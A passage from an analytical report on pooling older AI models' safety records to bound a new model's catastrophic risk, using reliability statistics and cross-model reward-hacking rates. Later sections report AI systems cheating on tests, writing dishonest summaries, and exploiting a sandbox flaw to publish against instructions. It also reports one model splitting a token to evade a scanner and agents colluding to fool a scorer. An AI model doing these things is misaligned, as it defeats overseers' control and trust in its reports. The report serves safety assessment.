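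Critics reply that writing down a guess can make it look like an estimate. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". The 56 percent growth from Firth's penalty would be a clear example if a developer published it without explaining its source. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is more careful. It takes the 75 percent probability of catastrophe in its main scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but says that its numbers "are not estimates" and repeats the analysis with probabilities of 25, 10 and 5 percent.

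Murray and colleagues defend numerical predictions because events can prove them wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and damage doesn't increase, the modelers have to review it, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This test works for ordinary cybercrime, where damage occurs every year. It works less well for catastrophes, because a steep slope and a flat one both predict no incidents if the hazards are low enough.

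A developer can calculate the fastest hazard growth that would still allow release, rather than present a single slope as an estimate. Suppose it will release the fifth model only if the bound on its hazard is below 0.01 per million hours. Given the incident-free record of the first four models, the bound meets that threshold only if hazard grew by no more than about 55 percent per generation, including the step to the fifth. The developer then needs evidence from outside the record that growth stayed within this limit.

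## What reliability engineering allows from an earlier software version

Engineers who replace one version of a safety-critical program with another also want to use the old version's record as evidence that the new one is reliable. They usually ask whether the new version is no worse than the old one, rather than how fast the failure rate is changing. An assessor's probability that the new version is no worse is called the confidence in improvement. It doesn't specify how much worse the new version might be if it is worse.

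Regulators in some industries already rely on this idea, as two examples from Littlewood and colleagues show. A manufacturer using the 510(k) process, the US Food and Drug Administration's simplified route for approving medical devices, must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French railway law requires that a system be "globally at least equivalent" in safety after a change. Both are looser than IEC 61508's requirement for an identical system. In 2020 Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified a belief in such equivalence, so they calculated what different values would justify.

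### Conservative Bayesian inference for one system

When there have been no failures, the result of an ordinary Bayesian analysis can depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody can defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the beliefs they can defend and takes the least favourable result across all priors that fit those beliefs.

Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car whose maker wants to claim fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the American average for human drivers. They suppose that the maker aimed for one per 10 billion miles, and that before any road testing an assessor is 90 percent confident the car meets this goal.

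The first step is to find the worst prior that fits this belief. It has to put 90 percent of its probability at or below the goal. The worst place for that 90 percent is exactly at the goal, because a safer car would be more likely to produce a clean record, so a clean record would count more in its favour. The worst place for the other 10 percent is just above the claimed limit, where the claim is false but the car is more likely to pass the test than any less safe car would be.

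The second step is to update this prior on the clean record. The odds that the claim is true start at 9 to 1. If p is the limit and g the goal, both per mile, then n clean miles multiply the odds by e^((p − g)n). For 95 percent confidence the odds have to reach 19 to 1, so

9 × e^((p − g)n) = 19, which gives n = 75.5 million miles.

The rule of three would require 300 million miles, so the prior belief reduces the required driving by about three quarters. A weak prior belief increases it. In a nearly identical example, Zhao and colleagues find that an assessor who is only 10 percent confident that the goal has been met needs 476 million miles, compared with 275 million by the RAND study's method. No amount of driving would support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

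### An old version and a new one

The 2020 work extends the method to an old system A and its replacement B. In the simplest case, the assessor knows A's failure probability p exactly and has confidence c that B's is no higher. If B is no worse than A, its failure probability is at most p. If B is worse, nothing the assessor has said rules out B failing every time. B's expected failure probability can therefore be as high as

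c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c.

If A fails once in a thousand demands (p = 0.001) and the assessor is 90 percent confident that B is no worse (c = 0.9), the upper bound on B's expected failure rate is about 0.10, or one in ten demands. Almost all of that comes from the 10 percent doubt about the change, so the bound would still be 0.10 if A never failed. To lower it to 0.002, the assessor would need 99.9 percent confidence that B is no worse.

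Testing B lowers the figure quickly at first. In the next table, the assessor is 99 percent sure that A's failure probability is at most 0.001 and 90 percent sure that B is no worse than A. In the last column, the assessor also believes that A has an even chance of being perfect, meaning that it would never fail.

| Clean demands on B | Worst-case expected failure probability of B | The same, if A may be perfect |
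|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.000037 |

Without the belief in perfection, the figure stops falling at 0.001. It would stay there even after a million clean demands, which a system with that failure probability would have practically no chance of surviving. The assessor said only that A's failure probability was at most 0.001 and that B's was no higher. Both statements hold if both probabilities are exactly 0.001, so the worst-case prior gives zero probability to anything lower, and Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability that starts at zero.

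If the earlier version, A, may be perfect, the later version, B, may be too. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that A is perfect and a 90 percent chance that B is at least as reliable as A. Then there is at least a 40 percent chance that both are perfect, and each demand that B handles without failure raises that chance.

An assessor who can state a complete distribution for A, instead of a single limit, also gets a lower floor. In one example, A's expected failure probability is about one in 1,000, and the assessor has 90 percent confidence in improvement, so the floor for B is about one in 10,000. The floor disappears only if the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A.

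An AI developer might claim this kind of perfection for old models that were too weak to cause a catastrophe. But the new model would then be no worse only if it could never cause one either. The more the developer relies on the old models' weakness, the harder it is to be confident that a stronger model is no worse.

### Why A's distribution is an optimistic prior for B

Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic for an assessor to take their distribution for A's failure probability as the prior for B and update it on B's tests, even if they are certain that B is no worse than A. The approach might seem cautious to such an assessor because it treats B as if it were A.

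Suppose, for example, that A's failure probability is either 0.0001 or 0.01, with even odds. If B has the same prior, 1,000 failure-free demands on B practically rule out 0.01, and B's expected failure probability falls to about 0.0001. Now suppose instead that the change reduced B's failure probability to 0.001 if A's was 0.01, and otherwise left it the same as A's. B is then certainly no worse than A. But a system with a failure probability of 0.001 has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 demands without failing, so the tests don't rule it out. B's expected failure probability after the tests is 0.00036, more than three times as high as when B had A's prior.

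The improvement replaced a bad system, which the tests would have exposed, with a mediocre one that often passes them. The shortcut is safe before B has run, and the error appears only as clean tests accumulate. In one of the paper's examples, after 100,000 clean demands on B, the shortcut gives an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, while the worst case is 26 in a million.

### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

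Zhao and colleagues apply the method to an updated car, but calculate confidence in a limit instead of an expected value. They show that the worst prior for one of these quantities gives optimistic answers for the other, so an assessor has to find the worst prior for each separately.

In their example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support the claim about A. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, A's miles count in full and B needs none of its own. This matches complete pooling when hazard has not risen. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that B is no worse, B needs about 19 million fatality-free miles. At 80 percent, it needs around 170 million, more than twice as many as A needed. B can need more than A because the assessment of A started from 90 percent confidence that A met its goal, while the assessment of B starts from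 the weaker assurance that B is probably no worse than A.

In 2021 Salako and colleagues examined what happens as A's record grows. Return to the car with a limit of one fatality per 100 million miles, and suppose the assessor is 95 percent confident that B is no worse than A. They also assume that no car can do better than one fatality in 10^15 miles, since a tyre or an engine can always fail. If the 90 percent belief about the goal applies only to A, the worst-case prior contains three possibilities:

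| Possibility | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| A and B both just meet the goal | 85% |
| A and B both just miss the limit | 10% |
| A is as good as a car can be, and B just misses the limit | 5% |

Confidence in B is the probability of the first possibility. Their formula gives the following values before B has driven at all.

| Clean miles driven by A | Confidence that B is within the limit |
|---|---|
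| 0 | 85% |
| 75.5 million | 90% |
| 529 million | 94% |
| 10 billion | 86% |
| 30 billion | 46% |
| 100 billion | Under 0.1% |

At first, A's clean miles raise confidence in B because they count against the second possibility. A car that averages a death every 100 million miles is unlikely to drive 500 million without one. Once the second possibility is nearly ruled out, more clean miles favor the third over the first, because A is nearly perfect in the third and only excellent in the first, and a nearly perfect car is more likely to have a very long clean record. Confidence in B then falls, because B is unacceptable in the third possibility. The turning point is at 529 million miles in this version of the example, and at 460 and 475 million in two others with slightly different beliefs.

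The arithmetic is correct. The assessor said that B was probably no worse than A, but B could still be worse in exactly the cases where A is excellent. If A has only a few clean miles, B would need more than the 75.5 million miles that a single car needs when the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car meets its own goal.

### An improvement whatever the old version's true rate

In 2022, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues removed this effect by having the assessor hold a stronger belief, that the probability of B being no worse than A is φ whatever A's true failure probability is. Under this belief, learning that A is excellent doesn't make it more likely that B is worse than A.

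They prove what happens as A's clean record grows without limit. If B has handled n clean demands of its own, the lowest confidence in B that the assessor's beliefs allow approaches

φ(1 − g)^n / (φ(1 − g)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n),

where g is again the goal and p the limit. Before B has handled any demands, n is zero and both powers equal 1. The expression is then φ/(φ + 1 − φ), which is just φ. An unlimited clean record of A therefore guarantees no more than φ until someone tests B.

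The cap exists because, in the worst case, the assessor ends up with two possibilities that differ only in B. A just meets the goal in both, so further evidence about A can't favour one over the other.

The expression is the formula for a single system, with φ replacing the prior confidence that the system met its goal. An unlimited clean record of A therefore has exactly the same effect as starting with a prior confidence of φ that B meets the goal.

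To apply this to the four generations of AI models, we treat the first three as A and the fourth as B, and count each agent-hour as one demand. We assume that the older models had an unlimited incident-free record instead of 900 million hours. The claim is that the fourth model's hazard is below the pooled bound of 0.003 per million hours, and the goal is a hundredth of that bound.

| Confidence φ that the fourth model is no worse | Confidence in the claim on release day | After its own 100 million hours | Own clean hours needed for 95% |
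|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 57% | 990 million |
| 80% | 80% | 84% | 525 million |
| 90% | 90% | 92% | 252 million |
| 95% | 95% | 96% | None |
| 99% | 99% | 99.3% | None |

Without older models, the zero-failure bound would require about a billion hours from the fourth model. An unlimited record from its predecessors reduces that requirement by almost nothing if the probability that the new model is no worse is 50 percent, and by three quarters if it is 90 percent. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues proved only the limiting case of an unlimited record, so the guarantee from 900 million hours may be weaker than these figures.

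### Adding a safeguard or training a more capable model

How high φ can be depends on what the developer changed. According to Salako and colleagues, the best case is a new version that consists of the old one plus an independent monitor that can intervene. A would then have failed on every demand on which B fails, so B's failure probability can't exceed A's, whatever A's is. An AI developer could make this argument after putting an extra filter around an unchanged model, if the filter can only block actions.

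Some doubt remains even then. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a new component can meet its specification better than the old one and still make the whole system less reliable, if the specification misdescribes what the system needs. For example, a filter that stops an agent halfway through a repair might leave things worse than if the agent had finished. The argument also depends on the model being used in the same way. If the developer responds to the new filter by giving the model access to more systems, the old record covers different demands from those the model now faces.

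The first step of the argument fails when a more capable model is trained. The new model may behave well on many requests where the old one would have done harm, but it may also be able to do harm on requests where the old one could not. Keeping the old safeguards doesn't fix this. Zhao and colleagues note that how often a car's safety subsystem succeeds depends on which dangerous situations the learned part of the car creates, and retraining changes those situations. They also expect human safety drivers to become less alert as the car improves.

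A developer could argue instead that its training methods have improved. But Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues explain that a better process supports only a claim about older and newer systems in general. If an assessor picked one of each at random, the newer one would usually be no worse. This is the weaker form of confidence in improvement, under which a very long record of A can count against B. They also note that a maker may change a car to improve its performance, which doesn't imply that the car is safer. Developers likewise train new AI models largely to make them more capable.

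A run of past improvements is also weak evidence that the latest release is an improvement. Zhao and colleagues argue that failures can become rarer over time even if some updates make things worse, and that a forecast based on the trend will miss a bad latest update until the next failure. With no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula of (n + 1)/(n + 2) would require 18 past releases, each known to be no more dangerous than the one before, to give 95 percent confidence that the same is true of the latest. For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50 percent as a cautious figure, since a programmer's fix is more likely to help than to harm. At 50 percent, the old record is worth almost nothing in the table above.

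The same mathematics covers one system in two environments, which may suit AI developers better. Salako and colleagues describe a stress test in which the kinds of demand that cause most failures come up more often than in real use, while the demands within each kind stay typical. The failure probability in real use is then no higher than in the test. But the tester has to know which kinds are dangerous and, for an AI model, also has to show that the model behaves the same way in the test and in real use. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of Ariane 5, where engineers reused the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket in the mistaken belief that the new environment would be no more demanding.

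### Evidence from a shared development process

An assessor can also judge the process that produced the software instead of comparing two versions, as in the 2018 work by Zhao and colleagues on perfect software. This approach requires the products to be random draws from the same process. That assumption is most convincing for one company's product line, built by the same team with the same methods and under similar budgets and deadlines, so that the products differ in quality only by chance. It is much less convincing for a broad class, such as all software built to a certain standard, because closer study would probably reveal systematic differences. The assessor must also select the earlier products in a way that doesn't correlate with their reliability.

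A developer builds successive AI models with much of the same team and methods, but the models differ systematically in capability. Counting only released models also introduces a selection effect, because it leaves out any that the developer held back as too dangerous.

Zhao and colleagues also found that clean records from earlier products can increase doubt about the process that made them. In one example, the assessor starts with a 5 percent doubt that the process makes perfect software at least 90 percent of the time. After ten earlier products with clean records, the doubt rises to 5.7 percent. This can happen because imperfect products that rarely fail can also have clean records. In the worst-case prior, the clean records raise the probability of a process that makes perfect products slightly less than 90 percent of the time and never makes unreliable ones.

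The doubt falls to about 2 percent if the assessor can say more about how often the process makes perfect software and can put a ceiling of just under 1 percent on the share of products that are imperfect but would pass the tests. For AI models, that share would include any model that runs for months without trouble but would cause a catastrophe only in some rare situation. It is hard to see what evidence would justify a ceiling that low.

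### Restarting the count after a failure

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright about systems that are repaired after failing during testing. According to that result, it is more cautious to assume the repair changed nothing, and to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the count, than to discard the record and start again.

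They then work out the worst case for one system, with or without failures. In their example, two assessors want to be about 99 percent sure that software will handle its next 46 demands. One uses a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely. The other keeps only the probabilities that prior gives to three ranges of failure probability: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000.

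| Failures so far | Total demands needed, uniform prior | Total demands needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

Littlewood and Strigini's assessor "with no prior opinion" uses the uniform prior. Even with no failures, an assessor who keeps only those three facts needs ten times as much testing, so the smaller testing requirement under the uniform prior depends mostly on that prior's exact shape.

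By the same reasoning, if one of a developer's models caused a catastrophe, the developer could not restore a clean record just by retraining the model and calling it a new generation. The developer would have to show that it had fixed the fault, and until then the cautious course is to count the catastrophe against the new model as well.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic to use

It seems odd to base decisions on these worst-case priors, since nobody believes them. Salako and colleagues agree that readers will rightly object to the possibility of a nearly perfect A followed by a B that just misses the limit, because experience would not typically support it. They reply that nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. The assessor may have further evidence that needs stating, may have made a mistake in turning the evidence into probabilities, or may be looking at the extreme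 case of something plausible. The 2022 result supports this reply, since stating one more belief removed the strange behaviour.

Salako and Muhammad find that if an assessor states very little about their beliefs and the system fails once, the worst-case chance of future success can be zero, however many successes came before. They call the objection that this is too conservative "misguided", because the method can only be as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow.

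Littlewood and colleagues accept that their worst-case results will sometimes be too conservative to use directly in a safety argument, and that an assessor may have to use a more optimistic method. They recommend checking that method by working out how much confidence in improvement the worst-case calculation would need to reach the same answer.

The objection is persuasive against the simple formula that gave 0.10, which allows B to fail on every demand if it is worse at all. A few hours of testing would rule that out. The objection is less persuasive against the prior that Salako and colleagues found hard to believe. It would be strange for a nearly perfect old version of a car's software to be followed by an unacceptable new one, but critics of pooling worry that a capable, dangerous AI model could follow one that was harmless because it was weak.

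The check that Littlewood and colleagues recommend can be applied to the four generations. A developer that pools all 1,000 million hours claims 95 percent confidence that the fourth model's hazard is below 0.003 per million hours. Under the 2022 assumptions, even an unlimited clean record of the older models supports that claim on release day only if φ is at least 95 percent. After the fourth model has run for 100 million hours without an incident, φ still has to be at least 93 percent. The incident-free hours can't determine φ, so the developer has to estimate it by comparing the models in other ways.

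## How much measured failure rates change between models

Catastrophes are too rare to show whether two AI models are alike, but agents regularly cheat on tests. Developers and outside testers have both given successive models the same tests, and the results show how much the rate of cheating can change from one release to the next.

### One test across twenty models

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished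 without reporting this. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
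| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Capability doesn't seem to explain such differences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used the same automated monitor to look for cheating by several models in hacking exercises. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time, and that the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI thinks the details of training matter a great deal. AISI's rates are lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cheating.

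The ranking of models also depends on which type of failure is measured. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

### Ratios of new rates to old

Developers publish similar measurements in system cards, which describe a model's tests at release. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on impossible tasks, with and without an instruction not to cheat. Digital Applied (2026) reports a test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in which a model had to summarise a coding session with failed tests and missing features. The failure rate is the share of summaries that were dishonest.

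| Older and newer model | Test | Old rate | New rate | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Opus 5.5 | Gray Swan's cheating test | 14.1% | 4.1% | 0.29 |
| Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% | 0.83 |
| Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | The same, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0.53 |
| Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% | 13.3% | 0.55 |
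| Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | The same, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% | 0.12 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 | Dishonest summaries | 65.2% | 3.7% | 0.06 |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 | Dishonest summaries | 3.7% | 6.0% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Neon | Gray Swan's cheating test | 62.8% | 8.0% | 0.13 |

The measured ratios in the four rows that compare Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview vary by a factor of seven. A developer that used one of them to convert incident-free hours on the older model into equivalent hours on the newer one could therefore choose among very different conversion rates.

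Most of the rates fell, but not steadily. Anthropic wrote in its sabotage report that Opus 4.6 showed about as much reward hacking as earlier models, except for a moderate rise in over-eager behaviour on computer-use tasks. The next model in the table cheated on such tasks about half as often. Dishonest summaries were about 18 times rarer in Opus 4.8 than in Sonnet 4.6, but became somewhat more common in Mythos 5.

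These ratios also give a rough estimate of τ, the between-model spread that the hierarchical model required and a clean record could not provide. If there is no trend and the logs of two models' rates are independent draws with standard deviation τ, the log of their ratio has variance 2τ². Half the average squared log ratio, taken over several ratios, therefore estimates τ².

Three Claude successions, with failure-rate ratios of 0.29, 0.83 and 1.6, give a τ of about 0.55. With that τ, an assessor who knew the typical rate would expect 95 percent of new models to stay below 2.5 times that rate. Adding the steepest fall in the Claude line and the fall from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon raises τ to about 1.2 and the multiple to about 7.

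This is a crude estimate from a few ratios on different tests, and some of the variation is chance. Gray Swan's interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so even if the 14.1 percent for Opus 5 were exact, the ratio could be between 0.09 and 0.55. The rise in dishonest summaries was only 2.3 percentage points.

Measured failure rates have generally fallen from one model to the next, but developers know about these failures and train against them, so the falls are weaker evidence about failures nobody has yet seen. The falls also may not continue. Anthropic, writing about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity incidents, said that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

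### What else changed between the models

Some of the ratios compare models of different sizes. Sonnet is smaller than Opus, and Flash is Google's line of smaller models, so the drops from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8 and from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon may partly reflect size. Models of the same generation can also differ a lot. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs on Gray Swan's test, a 2.4-fold difference.

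Changing the test can affect the measured failure rate as much as changing the model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent under the ordinary prompt to 8.5 percent under the strictest one, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The ratio between these rates, 0.26 for the same set of models, is a slightly steeper fall than that from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Four models cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure.

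The measured rate of cheating also depends on how testers look for it. Kouremetis contrasts these results with an audit by the US standards agency NIST that found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. NIST warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. A developer that improves its monitor between two releases could record a rise in cheating even if the new model cheats no more often than the old one.

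Models that recognise a test cause a more serious problem, because the ratio may then describe only behaviour under test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment and calls it very tentative. When a line added to the prompt said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for the earlier Fable 5.1. The ratio of new rate to old is 0.60 without the line and 0.13 with it. The second ratio would greatly exaggerate the improvement for an assessor who wanted to know how the models behave when nothing mentions a test.

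Anthropic has measured how often its models act on a suspicion that they are being tested. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a second model judged whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 32 percent of transcripts for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured failure rates for evaluation awareness.

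Safeguards also change between releases. Hazard depends on both a model and its safeguards, but many of these tests measure how often a model attempts something. A better filter can make the same attempts less dangerous without changing the measured rate.

### A model that kept trying

All these comparisons use tests that someone had already thought to write. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that failed in ways the company's existing tests did not cover. The model was designed to work by itself for very long periods and had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to it in 2026.

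When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment that separates an agent from other systems, they stopped and returned to the user, but the new model often looked for a way around those limits.

In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a substantial improvement. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent about an hour finding a vulnerability in it, then used it to post the result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission and the harm was small, but the company couldn't undo the release. Other contestants had already seen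 it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and tried to recover them from the computers that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them only when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked. It said in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI argues that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

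OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. Its models had been losing track of instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reads a session as a whole and can halt it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious circumvention.

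The replay is good evidence that the same failures are now less likely to get through. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, since OpenAI chose the situations because it already knew what had gone wrong in them. Faisal describes another unfamiliar failure from the same month, one that a test running one agent at a time can't produce. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool a benchmark's scorer, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

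### Why a new kind of failure is harder to pool

If only the rate of a familiar failure changes, an assessor can scale the old hours by the ratio of the rates. Suppose the first three generations in the running example were equally dangerous, and the fourth model's hazard is 0.29 times theirs, the ratio between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5. Each old hour then counts as 3.4 hours of the new model, and the bound falls to about 0.0009 catastrophic incidents per million agent-hours, below the pooled bound of 0.003.

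A new kind of failure has no old rate to compare. Let a be the hazard from failures that all four models share at the same rate, and b the hazard from failures that only the newest can commit. The chance of the clean record is

e^(−(1,000a + 100b)).

The 900 million older hours multiply a but not b. They help show that a is below 0.003, but b can still be as high as 0.03 if a is zero. A developer that relied on the measured fall in familiar failures would then have a bound about 30 times too low, and its tests would not reveal the error because they don't cover b. On release day, the record would put no limit on b.

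The long-running model is an example of how this can happen. It escaped the sandbox after an hour of trying. If earlier agents stopped at the first barrier, their sessions contained almost no exposure to that failure, however many hours they ran in total. The relevant evidence for b is how often a new release has brought a new kind of failure, so the sample size is the number of releases, which is small. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

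### Fewer failures with more serious means

Catastrophic hazard depends on the rate of lesser failures and also on how often such a failure leads to a catastrophe, which these tests don't measure. The hazard may therefore not move in step with the failure rate. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the cheating rate fell to 0.29 of its old value, but the hazard from cheating still went up if the chance that cheating leads to a catastrophe rose to more than 3.4 times its old value.

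Such a rise is plausible when capability is growing quickly. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, since more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. In one AISI test that was misconfigured and impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. In a table of cheating rates, this attempt would count the same as looking up an answer online.

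Failures can also become less frequent but more dangerous from one model to the next. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on OpenAI's tests, describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios, but able to evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Anthropic similarly judged that its best-aligned model posed more risk than its predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

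The measured rates are therefore strong evidence against treating successive models as interchangeable, since failure rates can rise or fall severalfold in one release. But they don't provide a value of τ or a slope for catastrophic hazard. An assessor who used the τ of 0.55 for catastrophic hazard would be assuming that a lesser failure is equally likely to become a catastrophe with every model, and greater capability is a reason to doubt that.

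## How AI developers use the record of earlier models

Without measurements of how much catastrophic hazard varies between models or how it changes from one model to the next, a developer has to judge how far its earlier models' record applies to a new one. Anthropic has published its reasoning about this since 2025. It grades risk in words such as "very low" and does not bound a rate of incidents, so its reasoning only loosely matches the statistical methods.

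| Report | Models | What Anthropic carries over | Closest statistical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 | The whole assessment, within set limits | Complete pooling inside the limits, none outside |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Experience with earlier models, alongside new tests | Partial pooling with a small spread |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | The same experience, with less weight | Partial pooling with a discount for capability |
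| August 2026 | Earlier models to Mythos 5 and Model 2 | The same experience, with more doubt about it | Partial pooling with a larger chance of a break |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | The August argument, with amendments | Confidence in improvement |

### The pilot report

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on Claude Opus 4's sabotage risk, the risk that the model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe. The company left most of the evidence from Opus 4's deployment out of its argument because it wanted reasoning it could readily apply to later models. The public has not yet used a new model, so an argument that relied on Opus 4's public use would not apply to it.

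Anthropic did almost the reverse of no pooling. It set aside the newest model's own exposure and used its experience with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the running example, this would mean bounding the fourth model's hazard using only the 900 million hours from earlier models, even after the fourth model had run for 100 million hours.

Anthropic used Sonnet 3.7 mainly as evidence about what Opus 4 was able to do. People inside and outside the company had spent at least several person-years looking for dangerous goals in Sonnet 3.7 and had seen no viable attempt at sabotage. When testers tried to get it to scheme, it was bad at doing so subtly. Anthropic argued that if Opus 4 was only moderately more capable, it was unlikely to deceive testers every time without being caught. It made a similar argument about reliability. Successive models had made fewer mistakes but still made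 many, so if Opus 4 was faking its mistakes, models would have had to go from real unreliability to skilled pretence in one step.

Anthropic decided that the report also covered Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The whole conclusion applies to each covered model, and any other model needs a new assessment, so coverage effectively determines which models count as one generation.

METR and an internal team reviewed the pilot. According to Anthropic, both endorsed its assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

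### When the argument for Opus 4.6 would lapse

The February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 relied on "experience with prior models" under the conditions described earlier: similar training, no dramatic gap in capability and no warning signs. Anthropic also listed changes that would cast doubt on the assessment. Several have numerical thresholds, most of which were already in the pilot.

| What the argument assumes | A change that would undermine it |
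|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | At least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes (practice attempts in training), or an equivalent jump in pretraining |
| Tests can still expose dangerous goals | A gain in reasoning ability worth at least three months of early-2025 progress |
| People can read the model's reasoning | A new mechanism that moves dramatically more reasoning out of readable text |
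| Someone has tested the model in use | Wide deployment of a newly fine-tuned model, except for patches using under 5 percent of the original fine-tuning compute |

The last condition applies to nearly every new model, because even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. Anthropic would accept repeating only some of the tests if the results were similar. The developer therefore needs some new evidence for a release, but can still use its experience with older models.

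Only some of these thresholds account for small increases that add up across models. The company measures the three months of progress from Opus 4.6, but it measures the fivefold increase from the previous covered model, so two consecutive fourfold increases would not cross the fivefold threshold.

A threshold also makes the discount change abruptly. A model with 4.9 times the training episodes stays under the limit and one with five times does not, though their hazards are probably almost the same. A regression on capability would discount the old record gradually.

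### From "very low" to "low"

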